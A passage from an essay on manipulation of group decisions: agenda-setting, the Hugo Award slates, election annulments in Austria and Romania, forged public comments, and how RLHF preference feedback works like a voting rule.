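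Fixing the order in advance prevents the chair from adapting her proposals to each vote. In the example with W, she can then get only X if each proposal must face the winner so far, but she still gets W if the committee adopts the first option to get a majority. A fixed order can even help a chair who could not otherwise get her favourite. She can threaten to follow her favourite with something the members would like less, and the threat is believable because a published agenda prevents her from changing the next proposal.

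So who fixes the order matters more than whether someone fixes it. A standing rule that the committee votes on the current policy last favours some options over others, as any order does. In the original cycle, with Z as the current policy, sophisticated voters would elect Y. But if the group adopted the rule before anyone knew the options, nobody chose the order to make Y win.

Work by Ali and colleagues suggests some less familiar precautions. A chair does best with a moderate number of rounds and a firm deadline, and other researchers have found that unlimited chances to reconsider severely restrict her power. Budgets need deadlines, but many decisions don't, so members could require a majority vote before the chair imposes one. They could also insist on separate votes on unrelated issues, so that she cannot gain control of a dispute about one tax rate by attaching spending projects to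 it.

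## Letting the result stand, annulling it or changing the rule

A group that discovers manipulation in one of its votes can accept the result, correct the count, hold the vote again, or accept the result and change the rule for next time. The choice depends mostly on whether anyone broke the rules and, if so, whether the breach could have changed who won.

Correcting the count is the least disruptive remedy for a breach, but it isn't always possible. Suppose B beats A by 55 votes to 45, and officials learn that eleven of the ballots were forged. If they can identify the forgeries and all eleven were for B, they can remove them and declare A the winner by 45 to 44. If they can't tell which ballots are forged, they don't know who won and need a new vote. If only nine ballots were forged, B would have won no matter which ones they were, so the result could stand.

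The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out a similar test. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, says courts should be able to annul an election if irregularities may have affected the outcome. It considers proof of an actual effect too strict a requirement, but says there must be genuine and objective doubt about the result. Norwegian and Romanian law seem to require that the irregularities more likely than not affected the result, while in Estonia and Mexico a possible effect is enough.

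Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential runoff of May 2016 because officials had mishandled postal votes and given early results to selected media. There was no evidence of intentional fraud. Alexander Van der Bellen won both the original runoff and the repeat. Ukraine's Supreme Court found widespread fraud in a 2004 runoff that officials said Viktor Yanukovych had won, and Viktor Yushchenko won the repeat.

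There are good reasons not to annul results too readily. Voters need to trust that their vote is final, and the Venice Commission warns that annulling elections over minor misconduct could lead to repeated elections with falling turnout. A new vote also can't exactly repeat the original, because circumstances have changed.

If nobody broke a rule, the case for accepting the result is stronger still, because people relied on the published rules when they decided how to vote, and anyone who changes those rules afterwards already knows which side the change will help. But accepting the result lets the manipulators keep what they won, and if the rule stays the same they can use the same tactic again.

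### The 2015 Hugo Awards

The Hugo Awards are annual science fiction prizes. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, vote on them in two stages. In 2015, each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists, along with an option called "No Award", and officials counted these ballots by the instant-runoff method.

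Two overlapping groups, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published lists of works, known as slates, and urged their followers to nominate them. *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) explains that slate voters were a minority, but everyone else spread their nominations thinly. In the novella category, 1,083 members nominated 201 different works. The five slate works received between 145 and 338 nominations each, and the most popular of the others received 124, according to the *2015 Hugo Award Statistics* (2015) published by Sasquan, that year's Worldcon. Slate works initially took every place in seven of the 17 categories.

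The slate voters paid for their memberships and used only their own ballots, so they acted within the written rules. It is less clear whether they broke an unwritten one. The writer Jo Walton, who researched the history of the awards, told Quinn and Schneier that between 1953 and 2014 slates "had never crossed anybody's mind". If so, members had not agreed not to organise slates, because they had never considered it. Other members could still complain that everyone understood a nomination to be a personal judgement of a work's quality. That complaint is fair against people who nominated works they hadn't read, but not against those who had read them and liked them.

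The organisers let the slate nominations stand and corrected the list of finalists only where the existing rules required it. In the novelette category, they removed a slate story with 165 nominations because it had come out in the wrong year. Locus' *2015 Hugo Awards Ballot, Revised Version* (2015) records that Thomas Olde Heuvelt's "The Day the World Turned Upside Down" replaced it. Only 72 members had nominated Olde Heuvelt's story, but it won, beating No Award by 2,618 votes to 2,078 in the last round.

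In the novel category, two slate authors gave up their places. The two books that replaced theirs finished first and second, and Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* won. This is good evidence that the slates' effect on the list of finalists mattered to the result, since they had at first kept out the two novels that voters liked best.

Where slate works held every place, members could not vote for the works that the slates had kept out. Many ranked No Award first instead, and it won five categories with a majority on the first count:

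| Category | Votes for No Award | Valid votes |
|---|---|---|
| Novella | 3,495 | 5,337 |
| Short story | 3,053 | 5,267 |
| Related work | 3,259 | 4,901 |
| Editor, short form | 2,672 | 4,850 |
| Editor, long form | 2,496 | 4,907 |

That equalled the number of No Award results in the prizes' previous history. *Hugo Awards 2015* (2015), on the blog From the Heart of Europe, points out that no slate nominee beat No Award outside the two film and television categories. The only slate nominee to win was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which had so many nominations that it would almost certainly have been a finalist without the slate.

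Voting for No Award was within the rules and let the members themselves decide what to do about the slates. But it left five categories without a winner, and a good story could lose because of who had recommended it. Some of these votes may also have been strategic, since a member who thought a slate story deserved the prize could misreport that view by ranking No Award above it to discourage future slates. Members who thought no slate work should win, however good, were voting sincerely.

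### Changing the nomination rule

At the 2015 Worldcon, members voted by 186 to 62 for a new way of counting nominations, called E Pluribus Hugo. Quinn and Schneier had helped to design it. Worldcon 75 (2017) describes the count as follows:

1. Each ballot has one point, divided equally among the works it names that are still in the running.
2. Officials find the two works with the fewest points.
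3. Of those two, they eliminate the one that fewer people nominated.
4. They divide the points again and repeat the process until only the finalists remain.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 voters nominate almost exactly the same five works, and the other 800 spread their nominations so widely that none of their works gets more than 160. Under the old rule, the slate takes all five places. Under the new one, each slate work starts with about 40 points. When two slate works have the lowest totals, they are compared and one is eliminated. The remaining four then have about 50 points each. The other voters' points also move from eliminated works to remaining ones, so slate works continue to be compared with each other and eliminated.

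Quinn and Schneier tested the rule by adding an imaginary bloc to the real nominations from 2014. The bloc's members all nominated the same five works, and nobody else nominated any of them. This is how large the bloc had to be, as a share of all voters, to win most or all of the five places reliably:

| Places won by the bloc | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
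| 5 | 19% | 54% |

They also applied the new rule to the 2015 nominations, leaving out one television category with unreliable data. In every category they tested, it would have put at least one work from outside the slates on the ballot. But the resulting list isn't necessarily what the members had really chosen, because people fill in their ballots with the counting rule in mind. If the organisers had used that list, they would have counted votes that some people would not have cast under the new rule. Before the first awards under that rule, in 2017, the leader of the Rabid Puppies cut his slate to one work in most categories. According to File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* (2022), he said the rule was the reason.

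Changing the rule only for the future avoided this problem, but it was slow. Amendments to the Hugo rules have to pass in two successive years, so the old rule still applied in 2016, when 61 of the same slate's choices reached the final ballot. In 2017 only eleven did. File 770, a science fiction news site that supports the new rule, credits the rule with the drop, though other amendments took effect that year too, and the slate's supporters may have been losing interest.

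The new rule is harder to explain, and its count is impractical to check by hand. Nicholas Whyte, who administered the 2017 awards, concluded that the rule made it relatively easier for a work to reach the ballot if many people nominated only that work. Members still voted 59 to 26 to keep the rule in 2022 (Standlee, 2022, *2022 WSFS Business Meeting Summary*).

A bloc can still vote strategically under the new rule. Quinn and Schneier argue that a bloc whose tastes don't overlap with anyone else's can gain at most one extra place by dividing its nominations cleverly among its members. To do this, it would need a precise estimate of the other works' totals, which it is very unlikely to have.

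### Lotteries, runoffs and secrecy

A group can remove the incentive for strategic voting by using one of the lottery rules that Gibbard identified in 1977. The median rule also removes it, but only when preferences are single-peaked. Checking voters' identities would prevent forged ballots but not strategic ones.

In the 45/30/25 election, drawing one ballot at random gives A a 45 per cent chance of winning. If one of C's supporters votes for B instead, C's chance drops from 25 per cent to 24 and B's rises from 30 to 31. A's chance stays at 45 per cent, and would do so even if all 25 of C's supporters switched. Switching makes the voter's favourite less likely to win and gains her nothing, so she should vote sincerely.

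But this means that an option 55 voters rank last has the best chance of winning, and its opponents can do nothing to lower that chance. B, the Condorcet winner, has only a 30 per cent chance, and even a candidate with a single supporter could win. Over a long series of votes, each side would win roughly in proportion to its size, which may appeal to a permanent minority. The rule is less attractive for a single important decision.

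Gibbard's result also allows a lottery that chooses two of the options at random and holds a majority vote between them, where nobody gains by voting insincerely. B wins if the lottery picks A and B or B and C, and C wins if it picks A and C:

| Procedure | Chance that A wins | Chance that B wins | Chance that C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality rule, everyone sincere | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality rule, C's supporters vote for B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
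| One ballot drawn at random | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Majority vote between two options drawn at random | 0% | 67% | 33% |

Drawing two options works better in this election because A can't win. In other elections, this method could elect an option that every voter ranks below another, if the better option wasn't drawn. Whoever writes the list of options can also change the odds by adding more.

Runoffs don't leave the result to chance, and they remove some reasons to vote strategically. With the same hundred voters, A and B reach the runoff, and B wins by 55 votes to 45. C's supporters can safely vote for C in the first round. But suppose fifteen of B's thirty supporters rank A second instead of C. B would still beat A in a runoff by 55 to 45, but A would now beat C by 60 to 40. If six of A's supporters vote for C in the first round, A gets 39 votes, C 31 and B 30, so B is eliminated and A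 beats C in the runoff. A runoff therefore makes it safer to vote for a weak candidate in the first round, but it can also reward voters who do so only to give their favourite an easier opponent. It also requires a second vote, unless voters rank the options in advance.

Another approach is to hide how other people intend to vote. If C's supporters did not know which candidates were ahead, they would have no reason to think a vote for B more useful than a vote for C. Keeping early results secret until the polls close is a modest form of this, and breaches of that secrecy were part of the reason for the Austrian annulment. Banning opinion polls would go much further, but it would restrict what people may publish. Parties could also still run private polls, so only well-connected voters would know when a strategic vote was useful. If the secrecy worked perfectly in the 45/30/25 election, everyone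 would vote sincerely and A would win, which is the result 55 voters like least.

### The annulled Romanian election

Strategic voting and slates raise the question of which rule to use next time. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, the Constitutional Court found that a candidate's campaign had broken the law, so the question was whether to let the result stand.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, unexpectedly came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with about 23 per cent of the vote. Two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the round. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. Two days later, the court unanimously annulled the whole election and ordered a new one. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in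 the runoff (International IDEA, *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election*, 2024).

According to the Venice Commission's summary, the court found that the notes showed the campaign had manipulated voters and distorted equality of opportunity between the candidates, by using digital technology and artificial intelligence in ways that were not transparent and broke electoral law. The court also cited campaign money from undeclared sources. The notes described coordinated activity on TikTok and paid promotion of Georgescu, who had declared that he spent nothing on his campaign. The court did not say that anyone had forged or miscounted ballots.

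The case resembles the invented poll in the hundred-voter election, except that Romania had written rules on campaign finance and transparency. Even a strict proceduralist could therefore recognise a breach, but she would still have to ask whether the penalty under those rules was annulment.

It is hard to say whether the breach changed the result. The second and third candidates each had just over 19 per cent. Georgescu would have missed the runoff if, without the unlawful campaigning, about one in six of his voters had stayed at home, or fewer if some had voted for the third-placed candidate instead. That is possible, especially since, according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, he was almost unknown a few weeks earlier. But a lawful online campaign can also make someone popular quickly, and the Venice Commission points out that success on social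 media is not itself a violation. The answer depends on how many votes Georgescu gained from the unlawful part of the campaign, and nobody could measure that by recounting the ballots.

Critics objected to the evidence and to how the court had acted on it. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference. Undeclared campaign money would break the law whether or not it came from Russia, which weakens this objection. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" and noted that the same court had declined to annul the round four days earlier.

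The court had also acted on its own initiative. Romanian law has a detailed procedure for annulling presidential elections at a competitor's request, but the court relied on its general constitutional duty to oversee them. The Venice Commission declined to judge the Romanian decision itself, but it recommended that courts annul elections on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and with a clear legal basis. It also said courts should hear the affected candidates, explain why the breach may have changed the outcome, and not rely solely on classified intelligence. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH, argues that the annulment fell short of the commission's procedural standards. The intelligence notes were public by the time of the ruling, but people who can read an agency's conclusions cannot necessarily test the evidence behind them.

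Defenders of the annulment can reply that the court had only two days before the runoff, and that removing an elected president afterwards would have been far more disruptive. The Venice Commission also accepts that rules on campaign money would lose their force if judges could never annul an election over a gross violation. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, called annulment "the only correct solution", as Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart* reports. But he was hardly neutral, since he had finished third, fewer than 3,000 votes short of the runoff.

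The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's appeal. The rejection does little to show that the annulment was justified, because the court has not applied the European Convention's right to free elections to presidential elections.

### When annulment respects the group's decision

The Venice Commission says that in an annulment "the judge overrules the expression of the opinion of the people". On the ballots-as-cast reading, this is right whenever the ballots are genuine and correctly counted. On the fair-conduct reading, a judge who orders a new vote after a serious breach that may have changed the result gives the group a chance to decide properly.

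This defence works only if the judges are enforcing rules that already applied when people voted, have evidence that both the winning and losing sides can examine, and have reason to think the breach could have changed who won. If they annul a result because they think the voters chose badly, or were too easily persuaded by lawful campaigning, they are replacing the group's decision with their own. One test is whether they would have annulled the election if a candidate they admired had won by the same means.

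By this standard, the Romanian annulment is defensible in principle, because the court cited breaches of existing electoral law. The case for it is weakest on whether those breaches changed the result. When a court acts on its own initiative, nobody else has to prove that they did, so the court has to explain why it is convinced. Georgescu's lead over third place was large enough that the unlawful campaigning could have changed the result only if it won him a substantial share of his voters.

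A court that annuls a result and declares the runner-up elected has chosen the winner itself, unless it can correct the count. A new vote returns the decision to the voters, but only if they have much the same options as before. In March 2025, the Romanian electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and the Constitutional Court upheld the ban. George Simion, another far-right candidate, led the first round on 4 May with about 41 per cent. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff on 18 May by about 54 per cent to 46.

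There may be good reasons to bar a candidate who has seriously broken electoral law, but they are separate from the reasons for holding a new vote. The rerun showed that Romanian voters preferred Dan to Simion, but not whether they would have chosen Georgescu in a lawful campaign, because he was no longer on the ballot.

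## Judging public consultations flooded with organised or forged comments

An election has a list of voters and a rule for counting their ballots, so a court can identify a breach and order a new vote. A public consultation usually has neither, since anyone may comment and the officials who asked for comments still make the decision. Whether forged or organised comments spoil the result therefore depends on what the comments were for.

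### What a consultation decides

When a US federal agency wants to make a rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and then decides on the final text. It has to respond to the substantive arguments it receives, and opponents can go to court if they think it hasn't. But the law governing this process doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they received (Marcum and Paine, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, 2026). Stuart Shapiro, a former official who has written about public comments, says that comment periods are "not a plebiscite, they're not a vote" (quoted in STAT, *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative*, 2026).

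On the procedural view, even a completely honest consultation does not produce the public's will, because it has no rule for turning comments into a decision. This is true whether an agency or an AI developer runs it. When a board decides by majority vote, for example, the rule counts only the members' votes, although the members may have read the comments before voting.

A comment may contain an argument, such as that a fee on furnaces would fall on tenants. It may also contain information about the sender, such as that she can't afford a new furnace, and it shows that one more person is for or against the proposal. The argument is just as useful to officials if the name on the letter is false, but the other two are worthless unless the sender exists and meant what she signed.

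The number of comments seems to matter in practice. *Conclusion*, a chapter from a study of comment campaigns, reports that agencies are more likely to address concerns about distributive justice when more people raise them. It also suggests pressure campaigns probably affect how members of Congress behave. So people have a reason to inflate the numbers, even where the law gives them no weight.

### The South Coast vote

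The South Coast Air Quality Management District controls air pollution in much of the Los Angeles area. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to shift households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set sales targets for electric appliances and put fees on gas ones, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

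Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments against the rules through CiviClick, a company that sells software for organising letters to officials and advertises it as AI-powered. The district usually gets only a handful of comments on an item, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had used its database to contact more than half a million people in the region. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who ran the campaign, said that the district had explained the cost of the rules poorly and that the campaign had made it easy for residents to object.

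The flood of emails made the district suspicious, and its cybersecurity team contacted a small number of the people named as senders. Only five replied. Two said they had sent a comment, and three said they knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that these three might have forgotten.

Three denials are a good reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence about the other 20,000 comments. Even if the five people were a random sample, anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent of the comments, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000, could have been unauthorised. The five may not have been typical either, since someone who finds a stranger's letter in her name has more reason to reply. The district itself said it had too few responses to draw a conclusion. With 400 replies from a random sample, it could have estimated the share to within about five percentage points.

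AI's role is also unclear. After the newspaper described the comments as the product of an AI-powered platform, Clevinger told the paper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though other CiviClick campaigns were using the tool. He would not explain how the company had produced the comments or found the people, citing confidentiality agreements. Because letters can be forged without AI, whether those people had agreed to send one matters more for judging the vote.

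Critics have claimed more than this evidence shows. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the California Air Resources Board, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the "flood of fake comments seemingly worked", and asked whether fossil fuel companies had paid for it. Klink has not said who paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. This connection supports Nichols's call for an investigation, but it doesn't show that Sempra funded the campaign. Three denials also don't show that most of the comments were fake.

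The evidence of forgery is stronger in a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area, over a rule to phase out gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company working for the Bay Area Council, a business group, sent regulators at least 85 letters. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters sent in their names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). If the company sent only 85 letters, more than one in nine was unauthorised. The council denied using AI. By then, the regulators' staff had recommended delaying the rule for a year.

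### Whether the comments changed the South Coast vote

Wilkins, in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, quotes Klink saying that CiviClick "made a massive difference in turning the tide". People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink was promoting his work in a sponsored interview, and people whose proposal has just lost may find it easier to blame a campaign than the proposal. The board also had other reasons to reject the rules. One member, Janet Nguyen, said the rules would penalise people by making appliances more expensive, and Klink says that almost 40 local governments had objected.

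The rules would have won a majority only if at least two of the seven members who voted no had voted yes. To show that the comments decided the result, one would have to find two members who voted no because of the comments.

That still wouldn't show that forgery decided the result. Suppose half of the 20,000 comments were forged. Without them, the board would still have received 10,000 objections, far more than the usual handful, and members who were impressed by 20,000 might have been just as impressed by 10,000. But a member who learned before the vote that thousands of comments were forged might have ignored the genuine ones too.

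On the ballots-as-cast reading, the board's decision stands, because twelve members cast their own votes and the count was correct. On the fair-conduct reading, the case resembles the invented poll in the hundred-voter election, where a lie about what other people wanted changed how some voters voted. But B's supporters abandoned B only because of the poll, whereas a board member who thought the rules too expensive would have rejected them anyway. The evidence so far is too weak to void the vote, but it justifies contacting several hundred of the supposed senders. If many deny writing, the board would have good reason to reconsider the rules.

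### The 2026 consultation on federal grants

In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for federal grants. Among other changes, they would let political appointees decide which research the government funds. When the consultation closed on 13 July, the official count was 496,769 comments (McKenzie, 2026, *Proposed Grantmaking Reforms Prompt Huge, Negative Response*).

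Two teams used large language models to classify the comments that the government had published by then. STAT and researchers at the University of North Carolina found that about 95 per cent of 52,322 comments opposed the proposal and 1 per cent supported it. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, found that 94 per cent of about 51,000 comments opposed it and 6 per cent supported it.

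Marcum and Haddad also grouped nearly identical comments to find the form letters, which made up about 16 per cent of the total. Only about one in eight opposing comments was a form letter, but nearly nine in ten supportive ones came from a single campaign. From their figures, we can work out roughly what happens if each form letter counts only once, however many people sent it:

| Method of counting | Against | In favour |
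|---|---|---|
| Every comment | 47,900 (94%) | 2,900 (6%) |
| Each form letter once | 42,000 (99%) | 400 (1%) |

Opponents far outnumber supporters either way, so organised campaigns cannot explain the lopsided result. The number of participants is much less certain. The government's website asked anyone who attached a file how many people the comment represented and added the answer to the official total without checking it. Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, tested this by entering 999,999 on an unrelated consultation, and its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

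They concluded that the true number for the grant rules was probably close to the 50,000 or so comments already published. That estimate was much too low, since in October Regulations.gov showed 496,606 comments received and 164,654 published (Marcum and Haddad, 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, had removed the question from the form in September.

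The gap of about 332,000 doesn't prove that anyone lied, because a group can honestly file one document on behalf of thousands of people. Outdoor Life reported that in another consultation, the conservation group Ducks Unlimited submitted a petition with 100,277 signatures as a single comment. One reader replied to Haddad and Marcum that they had audited such filings from 2005 to 2020 and found no inflated numbers from legitimate organisations. But the total doesn't show how much of the gap consists of real signatures.

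Many people nevertheless read the total as a measure of opinion. The American Council on Education's *Higher Education Groups Warn OMB Rule Would Shift Grant Decisions* (2026) stated that the vast majority of "nearly 500,000 comments" opposed the change, though the published analyses covered only about a tenth of them. The summary above Kovac's *Scientists overwhelmingly against rule change that would give political appointees say* (2026) referred to "hundreds of thousands of scientists". In Marcum and Haddad's sample, about 7,900 comments came from individual researchers and academics, and 39,000 from individuals with no stated affiliation.

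Even the 164,654 published comments would represent fewer than one in a thousand American adults, and people who feel strongly are more likely to write. The comments are good evidence that opposition was widespread among people who followed the issue, but they don't show what share of the public agreed. The lopsided count also doesn't oblige OMB to change the proposed rules, because the consultation wasn't a vote. OMB may still be ignoring good arguments if it adopts the rules unchanged. Joanne Padrón Carney of the American Association for the Advancement of Science told McKenzie that officials need to show they have read the concerns and are responding, "even if simply posting a counter argument".

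### The net-neutrality comments of 2017

The best-known earlier case shows that a large number of comments can mean little. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consulted on repealing net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and received about 22 million comments. International Business Times' *Net Neutrality Debate* describes a study that classed 20.33 million of them as form letters. Among the rest, 1.77 million opposed repeal and only 24,000 supported it. The study was paid for by a broadband industry group, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the opposition.

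The New York Attorney General's office investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. It attributed about 8.5 million to a campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry, in which contractors put people's names on comments without their consent. A college student used software to submit about 7.7 million comments for net neutrality under invented names.

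So many comments were forged on both sides that the overall balance was meaningless. But this doesn't show that forgery decided the outcome. The FCC repealed the rules that December, although nearly everyone who wrote an individual comment opposed repeal. If the commissioners weren't following the genuine comments, it is hard to argue that the forged ones misled them about what the public wanted.

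### Which comments pass the sorting test

The test for separating moves from violations asks whether someone used only the powers the rules gave her and left everyone else's as they were. The answer differs for the main kinds of organised comment, as does what officials can learn from each:

| Kind of comment | Within the rules? | What officials can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Form letter that the sender chose to send | Yes | One argument, and that another person supports it |
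| Letter from a paid campaign, sent with consent | Yes, unless a disclosure rule applies | The same, though the number of letters depends partly on the budget |
| AI-drafted letter that the sender approved | Yes, unless the rules forbid it | The same, but original wording is not a sign of independent thought |
| Letter in the name of someone who did not agree, or does not exist | No | At most an argument |

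Identical letters are weak evidence of fraud, because a form letter can express the view of someone who signed it but didn't write it, just as a party's manifesto can express the view of a voter who didn't write it. In July 2026, supportive comments on a proposed change to federal gun-purchase forms rose from 5.1 per cent of the total to 54 per cent within 72 hours. The Advocate quotes a commenter who called them "clearly fraudulent" because most of the new ones had the same text under different names, but a lawful campaign would produce the same pattern. To find out whether these letters were forged, someone would have to ask the people named on them.

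Paying a company to find willing senders is also within the rules if each sender agrees. Few groups can afford to contact half a million people, so paid campaigns give wealthy interests an advantage in persuading people to write, though each person still decides whether to do so. A campaign that hides its sponsor may still manipulate officials in Dowding and Oprea's sense, because it withholds information relevant to its intentions.

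An AI-drafted letter is like a form letter if a real person reads and approves it. AI can also help people who find official language difficult, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), accepts that AI has made it easier for individuals to take part. But software can also give every sender different wording, and Wilkins notes that CiviClick advertises "auto-randomizing" messages. Officials may assume that people who write in their own words have thought about the issue for themselves. A campaign that varies the wording to create this impression misleads officials, even if every sender consented. That could be a violation on the fair-conduct reading, but a strict proceduralist would have to find a written rule against it.

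A comment submitted under a forged identity fails the test on any interpretation. A forger who uses a real person's name speaks for her without her consent, and may put her on the public record as supporting something she opposes. If he invents the name, he still claims to be more people than he is. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes both kinds of forgery in Ohio, and notes that they dilute the influence of people who took the time to write. An official should still read a forged letter before discarding it, in case it contains a sound argument that nobody else has made.

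### Identity checks

Every way of protecting a consultation from forgery or flooding excludes someone. The most obvious protection is to check who is writing. GSA says practice varies widely between federal agencies, with some asking for a name and address and others accepting anonymous comments. Since 2021 the federal site has also used reCAPTCHA, a test that may stop a bot from filling in the form, but not a paid worker who types in other people's names.

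Asking senders to confirm their comments by email would catch more forgeries. It would work best as soon as a comment arrives, since a later check may get few replies even from genuine senders, as the South Coast district found. Requiring proof of identity would be even more reliable, but would deter people who have something to fear from a public record. Transgender people wrote many of the early comments against the gun-form proposal, and some might not have done so if they had needed to prove who they were. Undocumented immigrants might stay silent about a proposal to exclude them from the population counts used to divide seats in Congress.

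Small obstacles can also exclude people with little time. In August 2025 the GSA switched off a tool that let organisations collect comments on their own websites and pass them to the government. Skerry argues in *No Comment* that this gave an advantage to corporations and their lobbyists, who know the official site well. A critic complained to Common Dreams that everyone else has to find the right proposal, fill in a form and get past the CAPTCHA. But such tools also make mass filing easy. In 2017 one campaign group used a similar tool on the FCC's separate comment system to submit more than 1.6 million net-neutrality comments in a day.

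California has chosen to punish impersonation instead. A law signed in July 2026 bans organisations that employ lobbyists from using a person's name without permission in messages to state officials, according to a summary by the California State Assembly (2026). Senate Bill 1159, which became law in September, forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. It also says that agencies need not treat messages from AI as though they came from people. Honest commenters don't have to do anything extra under these laws, but someone has to discover a forgery before it can be punished. Senate Bill 1159 also wouldn't cover the South Coast letters if, as Clevinger says, AI did not write them. And officials who guess from a letter's style that a machine sent it may ignore a real person who only had help with the writing.

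### Grouping, sampling and ignoring the count

Officials can group duplicate comments to make a flood of them easier to read, without deciding which commenters are real. Marcum and Haddad note that the Environmental Protection Agency sometimes publishes one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. If it also reports how many people sent the letter, little is lost except any sentences that individuals added. If officials count each text only once, they give more weight to people who write easily than to those who rely on a union or charity to make their case. Grouping also fails when software varies the wording enough to hide a common source.

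The reader who had audited bulk filings suggested encouraging organisations to file their supporters' comments together and checking each organisation by its tax number. An organisation with a reputation to protect has a reason to report its numbers honestly. But neighbours who organise a petition over a weekend don't have a tax number, so they would have to find an established group to file it for them.

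Officials who want to know what residents think would do better to survey a random sample. No campaign can add people to the sample, and a survey of 1,000 residents would usually come within about three percentage points of the true figure if nearly everyone answered. However, sampling excludes almost everyone who wants to be heard. If a rule would ruin one resident in ten thousand, the sample would probably contain none of them. Many of those chosen may also know little about the proposal, and whoever writes the questions gains some of the power a chair has when setting an agenda.

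Ignoring the count is simplest, and US law already permits it. Flooding would be pointless if officials could be relied on to ignore the count. This approach works well for technical questions. Prasad observes in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* that comments from companies and organisations often contain legal or scientific detail, while mass comments mostly express support or opposition. On EdTech predicted that four legal filings on a 2026 education rule would matter far more than 6,000 other comments.

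But this favours people who can pay for lawyers and researchers. A tenant who can't afford a surcharge may have nothing to add to what a thousand others have written, but their number matters if the agency has assumed that hardly anyone would struggle to pay. An elected board member is also entitled to care how many people object, but she shouldn't treat 20,000 emails as 20,000 residents before anyone has checked a proper sample of them. A board that expects to be swayed by numbers should do that check before it votes.

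## Judging strategic input to AI models

Training an AI model on people's judgements is in one respect more like holding an election than running a consultation. The developer uses a fixed mathematical procedure to combine thousands of judgements into a single pattern of behaviour, whereas officials have no fixed rule for turning consultation comments into a decision. But the people who supply the judgements, unlike voters, may not know that they are helping to decide anything, and the developer chooses both the people and the questions.

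### How preference feedback becomes a model's behaviour

Preference feedback means people's judgements of which of two AI answers is better. Developers use it in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has four basic steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, known as a rater, says which answer is better, or ranks them all.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, so that the answers people preferred tend to score higher.
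4. The developer trains the original model to write answers that score well.

*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) compares the last step to giving bonuses for excellent project management.

Developers usually fit the scores by assuming that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual judgements most likely. If 75 of 100 raters prefer A, the best fit puts A about 1.1 points ahead. The formula describes a single typical rater who picks A three times out of four, although there may really be 75 people who always pick A and 25 who never do. In both cases, training pushes the model towards A. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports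 a related problem, that models earn the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not the raters largely agreed.

The reward model therefore acts as a voting rule. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard training implicitly uses a Borda count, which can give raters a reason to misreport. If a hundred raters with the preferences of the 55/45 election compared three answers in pairs, each pair equally often, the 45 who liked A best could lower B's score by always choosing C over it.

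Real raters seldom have such a simple opportunity. They judge answers to many different prompts, and the reward model generalises from these judgements to answers nobody has rated. Dishonestly marking down one answer achieves little, so a strategic rater would have to misreport in a consistent pattern, for instance by always marking down answers that criticise her party. She would also need some idea of how the developer combines the judgements.

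### Whether raters are voters

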